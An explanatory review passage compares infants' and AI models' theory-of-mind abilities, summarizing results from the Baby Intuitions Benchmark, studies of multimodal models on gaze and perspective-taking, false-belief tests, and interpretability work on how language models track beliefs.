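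This result is a problem for both theories. If toddlers understand mental states early, they should be able to tell knowledge from ignorance. Apperly and Butterfill's fast system should also let them do this, because its main function is to track what a person has and hasn't witnessed. Either toddlers of this age don't track this reliably, or they do and their glances don't show it. Schuwerk and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

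## Can AI systems read intentions from behavior, as infants do?

Current AI models can often tell what a person in an ordinary picture is trying to do. They are much less reliable at telling where someone is looking or accounting for what another person can't see. Humans develop these two abilities early, and the models lag further behind people on them than on recognizing goals. Sometimes a model misreads the picture, and sometimes it reads the picture correctly but doesn't use the information. The experiments that most closely copied the infant studies tested small specialized programs, not the models people use today.

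### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) adapts the classic infant experiments into a test that both infants and machines can take. In its silent animations, simple shapes without eyes or limbs move around a grid seen from above. In each episode, the viewer first watches eight short videos of a shape behaving consistently. A final video ends in either an expected or an unexpected way. As in Woodward's experiment with the two toys, the unexpected ending usually looks more like the earlier videos.

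For a program, prediction error takes the place of looking time. The program predicts what will happen next in the video, and the further the prediction is from what happens, the more the event counts as a surprise.

In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues showed the animations over video calls to 58 infants who were about 11 months old. Each task included 47 to 49 of them.

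| Task | Earlier videos | Ending that should surprise more | Infants' reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | A shape keeps going to one of two objects | The objects swap places and it goes to the other object | Looked longer |
| Multi-agent | A shape keeps going to one of two objects | The same shape, and not a new one, goes to the other object | No reliable difference |
| Inaccessible goal | A shape keeps going to one of two objects | It goes to the other object although it could still reach its usual one | No reliable difference |
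| Efficient agent | A shape goes around obstacles to an object | The obstacles change and it takes the old route, now a detour | Looked longer |
| Inefficient agent | A shape makes detours with nothing in its way | It still makes detours in a changed setting | No reliable difference |
| Instrumental action | A shape uses a key to remove a barrier around an object | It fetches the key although the barrier no longer blocks the object | No reliable difference |

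The infants expected the shapes to pursue objects rather than places, and to move efficiently. The result for objects is only just statistically significant, but both effects also appeared in an earlier experiment with 24 infants per task.

The other four results don't show that infants lack these abilities, because infants had passed similar tasks in other laboratories. Stojnić and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. In the multi-agent task, the new shape appeared only in the expected ending, and its novelty may have held infants' attention. Infants had no experience with the key and may not have understood what it did. In some tasks the layout of the obstacles changed before the final video, so infants may have thought they were looking at a different place.

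The inefficient-agent task is the hardest to interpret. Infants' reactions in it did not differ reliably from zero, or from their reactions in the efficient-agent task. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants expect efficiency by default, even from a shape that has been inefficient so far. This conclusion fits the data, but it relies partly on not having found a difference.

### How the first networks compared

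Stojnić and colleagues gave the same videos to three neural networks that had learned from thousands of simpler animations of the same kind. None was a language model or was trained on text, and the two whose size is on record had fewer than a million adjustable numbers each, compared with billions in a language model. Two of the networks predicted the shape's next movement, and the third predicted the next frame of the video.

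To compare machines with infants, the researchers put looking times and prediction errors on a common scale and calculated the root mean squared error:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\left(m_k - h_k\right)^2}$$

Here $m_k$ is a network's average standardized surprise at the unexpected ending of task $k$, and $h_k$ is the infants'. A lower score means a closer match. The three networks scored 0.297, 0.319 and 0.492. A hypothetical viewer that was never surprised scored 0.143, so it matched the infants more closely than any of the networks did.

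This comparison makes the networks look worse than they were. Every $m_k$ is 0 for the imaginary viewer, so its score measures only how strongly the infants reacted, and on average they reacted weakly. A program that solved all six tasks perfectly would also have matched the infants badly.

The individual tasks are better evidence. In the goal-directed task, one network predicted that the shape would return to the old place, and the other two made no clear prediction. All three predicted that an efficient shape would stay efficient, even more strongly than the infants did, but they didn't predict that a shape which had made detours would become efficient in a new setting. They had learned a regularity in how shapes move without connecting it to the shapes' goals.

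### What it took to solve the benchmark

Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, wrote a program that infers goals explicitly. It assumes that every shape prefers some objects to others and has a certain degree of efficiency, $\beta$, and it estimates both from the shape's behavior. This is close to the model of a rational agent that Liu and colleagues used for infants. The probability that a shape in position $s$ makes the move $a$ is

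$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\,Q(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\left(\beta\,Q(s,a')\right)}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total cost of reaching the goal after starting with that move, written as a negative number. Suppose a shape can choose between a route that costs 3 and one that costs 5. With $\beta = 1$ it takes the cheaper route 88 percent of the time, and with $\beta = 0$ it picks at random.

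After eight videos of needless detours, the program estimates that the shape's efficiency, $\beta$, is low, so it doesn't rate another detour as implausible. If a shape has always chosen the same object, the program predicts that the shape will choose that object again, wherever the object is. It rates a final video as implausible if it has to sharply revise its estimate of the shape's goal or efficiency, or if it can't explain the movements at all.

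The program was nearly perfect, but its designers had built much of the knowledge into it. They gave it the exact position of every shape, wall and key instead of a video. They also supplied the rules of the grid world (including how the lock works), a planner that calculates how much effort each route takes, and the principle that agents give up on goals they can't reach. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that a version that first converted 3D images into such a description did about as well. A program can therefore solve these tasks once someone gives it the idea of a goal-seeking agent, but writing down the rules of a kitchen or an office would be far harder.

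*Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants and Video Transformers* (Hein and Diepold, 2023) describes an attempt to train a transformer to learn the same knowledge from video. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models, but this one was tiny and handled no language. The table shows how often each system correctly identified the more surprising ending. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

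| Task | Three early networks | Video transformer | Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 26.3–48.3% | 82.1% | 99.7% |
| Multi-agent | 48.2–50.3% | 49.1% | 99.2% |
| Inaccessible goal | 74.0–81.6% | 89.8% | 99.7% |
| Efficient agent | 95.3–99.5% | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Inefficient agent | 50.1–73.8% | 29.5% | 96.6% |
| Instrumental action | 67.0–79.9% | 92.6% | 98.5% |

The transformer improved most on the goal-directed task, where it usually predicted that the shape would go to its preferred object. But it did no better than chance when the task required remembering which shape preferred which object. Hein and Diepold examined its predicted frames and found that in 27.9 percent of cases they showed the familiar shape in place of the new one.

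Its high score for instrumental action is also misleading. The transformer usually predicted that the key would vanish on the shape's first step, before the shape had picked it up. In 47 percent of cases, it predicted that this step would land at least partly on the key's position, though the key was usually far away. In the training videos, the key was always right beside the shape, so the transformer had apparently learned that coincidence instead of what keys are for.

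The transformer's responses in the inefficient-agent task were arguably closer to those of infants than a high score would have indicated, even though its score of 29.5 percent looks like its worst failure. The benchmark counts an answer as correct if a detour is more surprising from a previously efficient shape than from an inefficient one, but the transformer, like the infants, treated the two almost alike. A perfect score on a test based on infant research therefore doesn't mean that a system thinks as infants do.

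### Goals and viewpoints in pictures

The leading language models are now multimodal, which means that they accept images, and often video and sound, as well as text. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, tested 230 multimodal models on 12 basic abilities with 1,503 questions about pictures and videos. Four of the abilities show the pattern for two OpenAI models of the time:

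| Ability | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking another's viewpoint | 92.0% | 43.1% | 55.2% |
| Knowing that hidden objects still exist | 88.1% | 52.9% | 57.0% |
| Understanding intentions | 82.0% | 85.2% | 87.5% |
| Using tools | 91.9% | 96.9% | 98.2% |

*Vision Language Models See What You Want But Not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in more than 300 experiments, vision language models matched people at understanding intentions but were far behind at taking another person's viewpoint. Larger models were no better at taking viewpoints, although the 2024 version of the paper reports that they were better at understanding intentions. Gao and colleagues suggest that general knowledge may be enough to work out an intention, while taking a viewpoint requires an internal model of the scene. For example, a model trained on many descriptions of kitchens could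 guess why someone is carrying an empty kettle to the tap without following the person's movements.

Not every model fits this pattern, so a deployer can't assume that a particular system does. In Li and colleagues' results, the open model QVQ-72B-Preview scored 83 percent on viewpoints but only 31 percent on intentions.

Li and colleagues conclude that models are good at abilities that develop late in people and bad at those that develop early. This conclusion depends on their use of the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages to classify understanding intentions as a late ability, whereas infants show signs of reading goals in their first year. If understanding intentions is an early ability, the models are strong at one early social ability and weak at another. But infants aren't tested with multiple-choice questions about everyday scenes, and a model's success on those questions doesn't show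 that it could follow the goals of an unfamiliar shape in a grid.

### Newer models

Everyday knowledge helps much less in interpreting the movements of two triangles. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on short films of such triangles. In some films one triangle chases or follows the other, and in others one persuades, mocks or deceives the other. Each model described the films in its own words, and other language models graded each description from 0 to 5 for how much intention it attributed to the triangles.

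For the films of persuasion, mockery and deception, the models averaged 2.3, compared with 4.3 for adults in an earlier study, and every model scored below the adult average. For the films of chasing and following, the models' descriptions were much closer to those of adults. So the models were better at recognizing that a triangle had a goal than that it was trying to influence another character's mind, and children also learn to recognize goals first.

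The format may explain part of the gap. The models saw each film, about 20 seconds long, only as 16 still frames arranged in one picture, so they had to reconstruct the movement. Also, human raters had graded the adults' descriptions, while language models graded the machines'.

In *CoMMET*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested models with 591 illustrated children's stories and follow-up questions. A model got credit for its answers about a story only if all of them were right. The text contained all the necessary information in 399 stories, while in the other 192 the model also needed the pictures.

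| Stories | People | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text is enough (pictures also shown) | 81.0% | 92.5% | 88.0% |
| Pictures needed, all topics | 52.0% | 62.5% | 53.7% |
| Pictures needed, what someone perceives | 68.8% | 60.9% | 53.6% |
| Pictures needed, what someone intends | 40.0% | 26.8% | 24.4% |

Both models beat the human average overall, even when they needed the pictures, but they did worse than people on perception and intention. The human figures are only a rough guide, since they come from eight volunteers who each answered questions on 36 stories. Chen and colleagues report that some volunteers overthought the stories, missed details or gave answers that were too short.

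Claude Opus 4.7 scored 30 percentage points lower on stories that need pictures, and the volunteers scored 29 points lower, so these stories were probably just harder. The lower scores don't by themselves show that the models see badly.

In one story, a girl asks her father for "the big cookie". There are three cookies in the kitchen, but from where he stands the father can see only the small and medium ones, so he will pack the medium one. Most models chose the largest. When Chen and colleagues told them that the father had packed the medium cookie and asked why, models such as GPT-5.4 replied that the big one might be too large for a snack, which is plausible but ignores what the father could see.

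### Seeing and reasoning

The cookie story doesn't show whether the models misread the picture or failed to consider the father's view of it. In other experiments that separate the two, models have both problems.

Judging where a person is looking is mainly a visual problem. For *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) took 1,360 photos of a man looking at one of several objects on a table. The human results come from 59 people who saw a similar set of photos.

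| Objects on the table | People | GPT-5.2 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 94% | 64% | 50% |
| Three | 88% | 46% | 33% |
| Four | 76% | 31% | 25% |

In some photos the man kept his head still and moved only his eyes. GPT-5.2 tended to choose the object his head was facing, and the direction of his eyes hardly affected its answers. Sharper images didn't help. Listing the objects from left to right improved its accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, so naming or finding the objects wasn't the main difficulty. Even when his head and eyes pointed the same way, the models were less accurate than people.

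The researchers asked for an answer without written reasoning, and the main set of photos shows only one man, so the exact figures may not apply in other settings. But a system that tracks head direction instead of eye direction will misjudge where a customer is looking when he faces the clerk and glances at the exit.

The Director Task, which psychologists developed for people, shows the other problem. In the version by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, the model sees a small, a medium and a large block. A partition hides the large block from a "director" on the far side, so when the director asks for the largest block, they must mean the medium one.

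The nine models were right 71 percent of the time when asked which blocks the director could see, but only 12 percent of the time when asked which block to move. They usually chose the one hidden from the director. Gemini 3.0 Pro got all 12 scenes right, while the other eight models together got one right out of 96. The models could follow the instruction itself. Each of the seven models tested on a control version, where the right block was also the right one from the model's own position, got at least 11 of 12 scenes right.

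The models therefore often had the information they needed and didn't use it. Accuracy rose from 12 to 59 percent when the models had to state what the director could see before choosing a block. GPT-5.5 went from 0 to 10 correct scenes out of 12, but GPT-5.4 stayed at 0. Several models also did much better when they could reason in writing. A deployer may be able to prevent some of these errors by having the system first list what the other person can see, but only a test will show whether this works for a particular model.

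People make this mistake too. In an earlier study with real objects, children of about six reached for something the other person couldn't see on 52 percent of trials, and adults did so on 24 percent. So the Director Task isn't something infants can do and machines can't. A clearer sign that the models lag is that they got a simpler question, which blocks the director can see, wrong more than a quarter of the time.

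Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, tested more directly whether vision causes the difficulty. They gave four older OpenAI models a similar task with a grid of objects, once as an image and once as a diagram made of text. The models did better with text, so reading the image was part of the difficulty, but they struggled with the same kinds of trials in both versions. When the instruction used a word such as "topmost" or "leftmost", the reasoning model o3 was right 97 percent of the time if no hidden object fitted the description, and 37 percent if one did.

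A second experiment by Prunty and colleagues suggests how the models get some viewpoints right. The researchers showed them a person from above, with a number or letter on the floor, and asked what the person would see. A 6, for example, looks like a 9 from the opposite side. The reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did best when the person faced the same way as the viewer or exactly the opposite way, and worse at the angles in between. This pattern would result if they followed a simple rule for turning things upside down. People are accurate at all angles but take longer the further the viewpoint is from their own, as if they were rotating the scene in their minds.

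### People in video

Real-life social situations involve speech, faces and movement at once. *Social Signal Bench* (2026), a test from November, requires models to detect ten signals in video, including confusion, skepticism, stress and disagreement. Its main measure is a version of the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model misses signals or reports ones that aren't there. The best of six leading models, Muse Spark 1.3, scored 40.9, and five of the six were within 1.3 points of one another.

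The 41 percent figure means that the models' readings often differ from the reference answers, which combine the judgments of several people. It doesn't mean that the models have 41 percent of human ability, because people often see different things in the same face, and a single human rater can score lower than a model. A company that wanted to flag confused customers automatically would have to expect many missed cases, false alarms or both.

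*FriendBench* (2026) finds that the best models are now as accurate as a crowd of people at judging how familiar two people are with each other. However, the models rely more on speech and less on what they see than people do. They also favor one of the two possible answers, while people choose both about equally often.

Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore make very different mistakes. Suppose a test contains 50 pairs of friends and 50 pairs of strangers. One judge mistakes 15 pairs of friends for strangers and 15 pairs of strangers for friends. The other mistakes 28 pairs of friends for strangers and only 2 pairs of strangers for friends. Both are right 70 percent of the time, but the second fails to recognize more than half of the pairs of friends.

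## How well do language models reason about beliefs in written tests?

Leading language models answer standard questions about false beliefs almost perfectly. They are less reliable when a small change to the story gives a character more information, and many do badly on written questions about what someone else can see. Written tests have no pictures to misread, so mistakes on them reveal more about a model's reasoning than mistakes on visual tests do. Correct answers are harder to interpret, because the model's training data probably included the classic stories and many discussions of them.

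These tests measure literal theory of mind, the ability to answer questions about mental states correctly. It takes different tests to measure functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's behavior to those states.

### What each answer would show

The best-known false-belief story has the same structure as the Maxi task but involves two sisters, Sally and Anne. In the version used in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), Sally puts a sandwich on the table and leaves, and Anne moves it under the couch. The tester asks where the sandwich is and where Sally will look for it when she comes back.

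| Where is the sandwich? | Where will Sally look? | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Under the couch | On the table | The test-taker separates Sally's belief from the facts |
| Under the couch | Under the couch | The test-taker followed the story but expects Sally to know what the reader knows, as most 3-year-olds do |
| On the table | On the table | The test-taker missed the move, so the second answer is right by accident |

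Even the answers in the first row don't prove that a model has reasoned about Sally's mind. It may have learned that characters in such stories always look where the object was originally. It may also use general knowledge. Hu and colleagues imagine a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there.

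A second type of story, like the bandage-box task for children, is about contents instead of location. A bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", so Sam, who reads the label and can't see inside, should expect chocolate.

Perturbation tests are one way to detect shortcuts. They change a small detail that should change the answer, or one that should not, to see whether the system responds correctly. For example, if the bag is made transparent, Sam can see the popcorn, so the label shouldn't mislead her.

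### The early dispute

Michal Kosinski gave both types of story to 11 language models and compared their results with those of children in earlier studies. GPT-4 solved 75 percent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski concluded that either language models had developed theory of mind without anyone intending it, or the classic tasks don't measure theory of mind.

In 2023 Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, made small changes to such stories, and models that had solved the originals failed. For example, when he made the bag transparent, they still predicted that the character would believe the label.

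In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave a wider set of tests to people and to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B. They wrote new items for each published test they used, in case the models had memorized the old ones. Both people and models were almost perfect on false beliefs. GPT-4 did better than people at recognizing irony, understanding hints, and explaining stories about things like lies and misunderstandings.

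GPT-4 did worse than people on only one test, a test about faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible. GPT-4 identified the remark as hurtful. But when the researchers asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it tended to reply that the story didn't make this clear, when the expected answer was that she didn't know.

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations for GPT-4's score, which was below the human level. The model might be unable to infer what Lisa knew. It might consider the right possibility but be unable to tell that it was the more likely one. Or it might identify the more likely possibility but be too cautious to commit to it. When they instead asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't, GPT-4 answered correctly every time, which supports the third explanation.

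LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on most of the other tests, scored higher than people on the faux pas test. However, the correct answer to the key question was always "no", so a model that tends to say people don't know things would score very well. Follow-up tests suggested that LLaMA2 had this bias.

Strachan and colleagues also tried alterations like Ullman's, and the GPT models again did poorly. But the 757 people who took the same test also failed half of the alterations. Hu and colleagues point out that the models still did significantly worse than people. Still, the experiment weakened the assumption that any adult would find these alterations easy.

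### Reasoning models and altered stories

The models in that dispute answered more or less immediately. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Much of this training uses verifiable rewards, which are based on answers that a computer can check automatically, such as proofs or code that can be run against tests.

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini, and Claude with its reasoning switched on and off. They used three Sally-Anne stories about what a character believes and three second-order ones about what one character thinks another believes. Every system got a perfect score except Grok 3 mini, which scored 0.67 out of 1 on the second-order stories.

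Three stories are too few to show that a model is reliable. A model that was right only 80 percent of the time would still get all three right in about half of such tests.

The systems also did well on subtler material. They made no mistakes on stories about lies, pretend play, jokes, white lies and misunderstandings, and only a few on sarcasm and double bluffs. In one story, a boy spills flour all over the kitchen, and his father walks in and remarks how clean everything is. Claude and Grok considered sarcasm but answered that the father hadn't noticed the mess yet. On longer stories with several layers of mental states, Claude answered every question correctly with reasoning and 92 percent correctly without it.

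Ullman's alterations are public, so newer models may have seen them in training. De Haan and colleagues therefore wrote new stories on the same principles, with two questions each. A system scored 1 for a correct answer with sound reasoning, and 0.5 if its reasoning came close or if it corrected itself when asked to explain. The table shows the average score for each story.

| Altered story | Claude, reasoning on | Claude, reasoning off | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok 3 mini |
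|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shoebox with a false label is see-through | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| A driver who can't read looks at a road sign | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| A trusted friend has said that the label is false | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| The character filled and labeled the box himself | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Someone moves a flower from a transparent bag to an aquarium | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
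| Someone moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone moves a flower but phones the owner about it first | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the suitcase story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase and leaves. When Adu comes back and enters the room, the flower is in plain view, so according to de Haan and colleagues he will look for it on the suitcase. Every system answered that he would look on the chest. In its summary of its reasoning, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and did not mention what Adu would see when he came in.

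De Haan and colleagues suggest that these two stories are hard because the reader has to picture the scene. The wording of the stories fits this explanation. The reader is told in the shoebox story that one can see what is inside, and in the phone story that Adu believes the caller. In the two stories that nearly every system failed, the reader has to infer that the flower would be visible. Models have similar trouble with pictures, where they often ignore what another person can or can't see.

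But the two stories are weak evidence, because no people took this test. The suitcase story states that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, which could lead readers to expect a mistake. It's also unclear whether the question is about the moment he opens the door or a moment later. Some people would probably say "the chest" too, given how many failed the alterations that Strachan and colleagues tried.

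### More robust, or a new ability?

Claude got full marks on five of the seven altered stories with reasoning and on one without it. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to the model finding the right answer more consistently, not to a new ability to think about minds.

The difference is easiest to see with repeated attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in $k$ independent attempts is

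$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that has a probability of $p = 0.2$ of solving a problem on each attempt usually fails, but it has an almost 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Training that raises $p$ to 0.9 makes the model far more useful but doesn't give it a new ability, which would mean solving problems for which $p$ had been practically zero. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that training with verifiable rewards mostly raises $p$ on problems the model could already sometimes solve, and de Haan and colleagues extend this conclusion to theory of mind.

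In one of their examples, Jake puts toys in a shoebox and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself and explained that Jake had just put the toys in. It seems to have had the knowledge it needed but not used it the first time. However, Claude may have taken the follow-up question as a hint that its first answer was wrong, since its reply began "You're right to question this!"

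The argument is plausible but not yet well tested. De Haan and colleagues didn't measure success over many attempts, and they acknowledge that Claude with its reasoning switched off isn't the same as Claude before reasoning training. There were also only 14 questions about the altered stories.

They find further support in benchmark results that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025. One benchmark, FANToM, uses conversations in which some participants miss part of what is said. Its strictest score requires a model to answer every question about a conversation correctly. On that score, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview got 44.4 percent, compared with 11.1 percent for GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model.

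Another benchmark in the same data mixes false-belief stories with true-belief ones, in which the character knows where the object is.

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

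As o3-mini reasoned for longer, it became almost perfect on false beliefs and much worse on true ones, while its average hardly changed. It apparently developed a bias toward finding mistaken beliefs, even where there were none. The same bias could explain the answers to the suitcase story. More reasoning doesn't always have this effect. The full o1 model improved on true beliefs when it reasoned for longer, though only from 37 to 49 percent. A test that contains only false-belief stories would not detect this bias and would give the most biased model the highest score.

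### A profile across 46 kinds of task

False belief is only one part of theory of mind. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) adapted or designed 46 kinds of task, with 8,513 multiple-choice questions. They gave the questions in Chinese and English to 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025. Meta's Llama 2 models got about half the questions right, while GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got more than 80 percent right.

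Scores differed greatly between topics, which the averages do not show. Most results for emotions, desires and non-literal speech such as sarcasm were between 80 and 95 percent. Results for beliefs and knowledge varied widely from model to model. On questions about what another person perceives, the median was about 20 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. This suggests that something in the questions drew models toward a particular wrong answer, possibly the view from their own side.

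Scores also varied between tasks in the same category. Models averaged about 95 percent on stories in which a character keeps an earlier wish after an interruption, but only about 60 percent when they had to choose the food that someone with different tastes would want. Understanding that people want different things is the first step on Wellman and Liu's scale for children.

GPT-5.1 shows a similar reversal. It scored 96 percent on hidden emotions, the last step on that scale, but 62 percent on a task similar to the third step, about how people's knowledge depends on what they have seen. A child who passed the last step would probably also pass the third.

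Some details of the method make the exact figures less certain. Models were told to answer without reasoning, which probably lowered their scores. GPT-5.1 wrote the first drafts of most questions and was also one of the models tested. Human annotators checked the questions, but on one set about second-order beliefs, two annotators chose the same answer only 72 percent of the time before the team revised or removed faulty items. Some low scores for nested beliefs may therefore reflect unclear questions. This concern doesn't apply to the food task, where the annotators always agreed.

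The models of late 2026 are stronger than any in this test. The closest evidence comes from Claude Opus 4.7, which did better than human volunteers on Chen and colleagues' children's stories when the text contained all the necessary information. That result suggests that models have kept improving on written stories, but it doesn't show whether they still struggle with questions about perception.

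### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

Most adults can keep track of at least five mental states nested inside one another, as in "I believe that you think that I imagine that you want me to believe". *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) calls this example fifth-order because it contains five mental states. "I think you believe" contains two, so it is second-order.

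The test used seven new stories of about 200 words, each with 20 statements to judge true or false. Half of the statements were about mental states, from the second to the sixth order. The other half were about facts and had a matching number of parts, to check whether readers could follow long sentences and remember the story. More than 29,000 people in the United Kingdom judged one statement each.

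GPT-4 did about as well as people overall and better on sixth-order statements. Google's Flan-PaLM came close to the human level. An older Google model, LaMDA, answered "true" every time and so got exactly half of the statements right.

Street and colleagues counted the majority's verdict on each statement as the human answer. A majority is usually right more often than a single person, so the human standard was higher than it may appear. The advantage at the sixth order is less certain because it depends on only 14 statements. The models are also old, since the team tested them between February 2023 and January 2024.

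GPT-4 could therefore match a group of adults at following nested beliefs that many people find exhausting, while GPT models of the same period failed simple alterations to false-belief stories. People find nested beliefs hard partly because their memory is limited. A language model has access to the whole story while it answers, so the number of layers may be a poor measure of difficulty for it.

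### What counts as theory of mind?

Hu and colleagues argue that the two sides of the early dispute were often answering different questions. They describe theory of mind as a function $f$ that takes a person's observed actions $A$ and returns the mental states $M$ behind them:

$$f(A) = M$$

A researcher can ask whether a model gives the same $M$ as people do, or whether it uses the same $f$ to get there. Positive findings such as Kosinski's mostly concern the first question, while studies with altered stories are meant to test the second. Both sides can be right, because a model can give the same $M$ without using the same $f$. For example, a program that looks up products in a stored table gives the same answers as someone who multiplies, until it is given a pair of numbers that isn't in the table.

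If somebody adds the missing pair after each failure, the program's score rises although its method never changes. Hu and colleagues call the equivalent in language models "training away". A company may train its model on the test questions it failed, and outsiders then can't tell whether the next version reasons better or has merely seen the questions. New questions help only once if the company can collect those too. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing open models that nobody updates during the research.

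A model can also fail for reasons that have little to do with theory of mind. To solve the transparent-bag story, it has to know what transparency implies and apply that to Sam. A longer or stranger story demands more memory and vocabulary. Wording can also mislead a model. One published test item includes a hard drive with a "confusingly" wrong label, which the new engineer's boss tells her to ignore. The word "confusingly" suggests that the engineer will be confused, but the correct answer is that she isn't.

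These objections matter more to scientists, who want to know whether a model fails because it doesn't understand beliefs or because it doesn't understand that people can see through transparent plastic. They matter less to people deploying a model, because a customer-service system that misjudges what a customer has seen will give the wrong answer in either case. Hu and colleagues accept that the strictest tests may be appropriate where a system could cause emotional or physical harm.

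### How models keep track of beliefs

Researchers can study $f$ more directly by examining a model's internal activity. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, mainly with Meta's Llama-3-70B. In their stories, two people each fill an opaque container. For example, Bob fills the first with beer and Carla the second with coffee, and neither knows what the other has done. The question is what one of them believes is in a container.

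A language model processes text in a series of layers and keeps an internal record at each word. Prakash and colleagues found evidence that the model solves the task in these steps:

1. It marks each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the second container beside the mark for the second drink.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the second container, it copies their marks to the end of the text and uses them to find the matching record, which supplies the mark "second drink".
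4. It uses this mark to look back to the second drink and retrieve the word "coffee".

The evidence comes from experiments that copy a model's internal activity from one story to another. Suppose the answer in the original story is "coffee", and a second story reverses the order and uses different drinks, so that tea comes first and the answer is "tea". The researchers copy the activity at the end of the second text into the same place in the first. If they do this after layer 56, the model answers "tea", because by then it has already retrieved the word.

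Copying the activity between layers 34 and 52 makes the model answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This happens because the copied activity contains the instruction to fetch the first drink, which is beer in the original story. The result would be hard to explain if the model had only memorized which words go together.

The model uses another mechanism when a story includes a sentence saying that Bob can see what Carla does. It marks this sentence, and while processing the question it uses the mark to add information about Carla's actions to what Bob knows. If the researchers copy in the relevant activity from a story in which Bob can see Carla, the model's answer changes from "unknown" to the name of the drink. They are less sure exactly what information the model retrieves in this step.

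These experiments are good evidence that the models use a systematic method, at least for some stories. But Prakash and colleagues examined 80 examples that the model answered correctly, all with two characters and the same simple structure. The stories also state who can see whom, which the reader of the suitcase story has to infer. The experiments don't show what happens inside a model when it gets a story like that wrong.

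These findings also do not show that the model has a concept of belief. Matching a person and a container to a drink is a general way of keeping records, and it could also answer a question about who poured what. It somewhat resembles the fast system that Apperly and Butterfill propose in people, which also relies on simple records. The mechanism for visibility is closer to theory of mind, because it changes what a character knows based on what that character can see.

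### Belief or bookkeeping?

A model can get a story about beliefs wrong because it misread an event, lost track of where things were, or drew the wrong conclusion about someone's mind. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, separated these causes by using an ordinary computer program for part of the work.

The language model first translates the story into a starting situation and a list of actions, such as "move", "open" or "tell". A program then goes through the list, rejects impossible actions, and records where everything is and who has seen or heard what. Finally, the model answers the question using this record. The table shows GPT-4o's results on two difficult benchmarks. MMToM-QA is about people looking for things at home, and MuMa-ToM involves several people.

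| Benchmark | GPT-4o reasoning by itself | With a structured list of actions | With the program's record as well | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA | 61.4% | 77.4% | 88.3% | 82.5% |
| MuMa-ToM | 41.8% | 79.6% | 88.8% | 93.5% |

Yi and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks mainly test reading and record keeping, and that the remaining weakness in reasoning about minds is small. They inspected 40 of the remaining errors and attributed 13 to a faulty record and 27 to faulty reasoning. In one of the reasoning errors, Karen opens a microwave, sees some chips and leaves them there. GPT-4o inferred that she was looking for chips, although someone who sees an object and leaves it probably doesn't want it.

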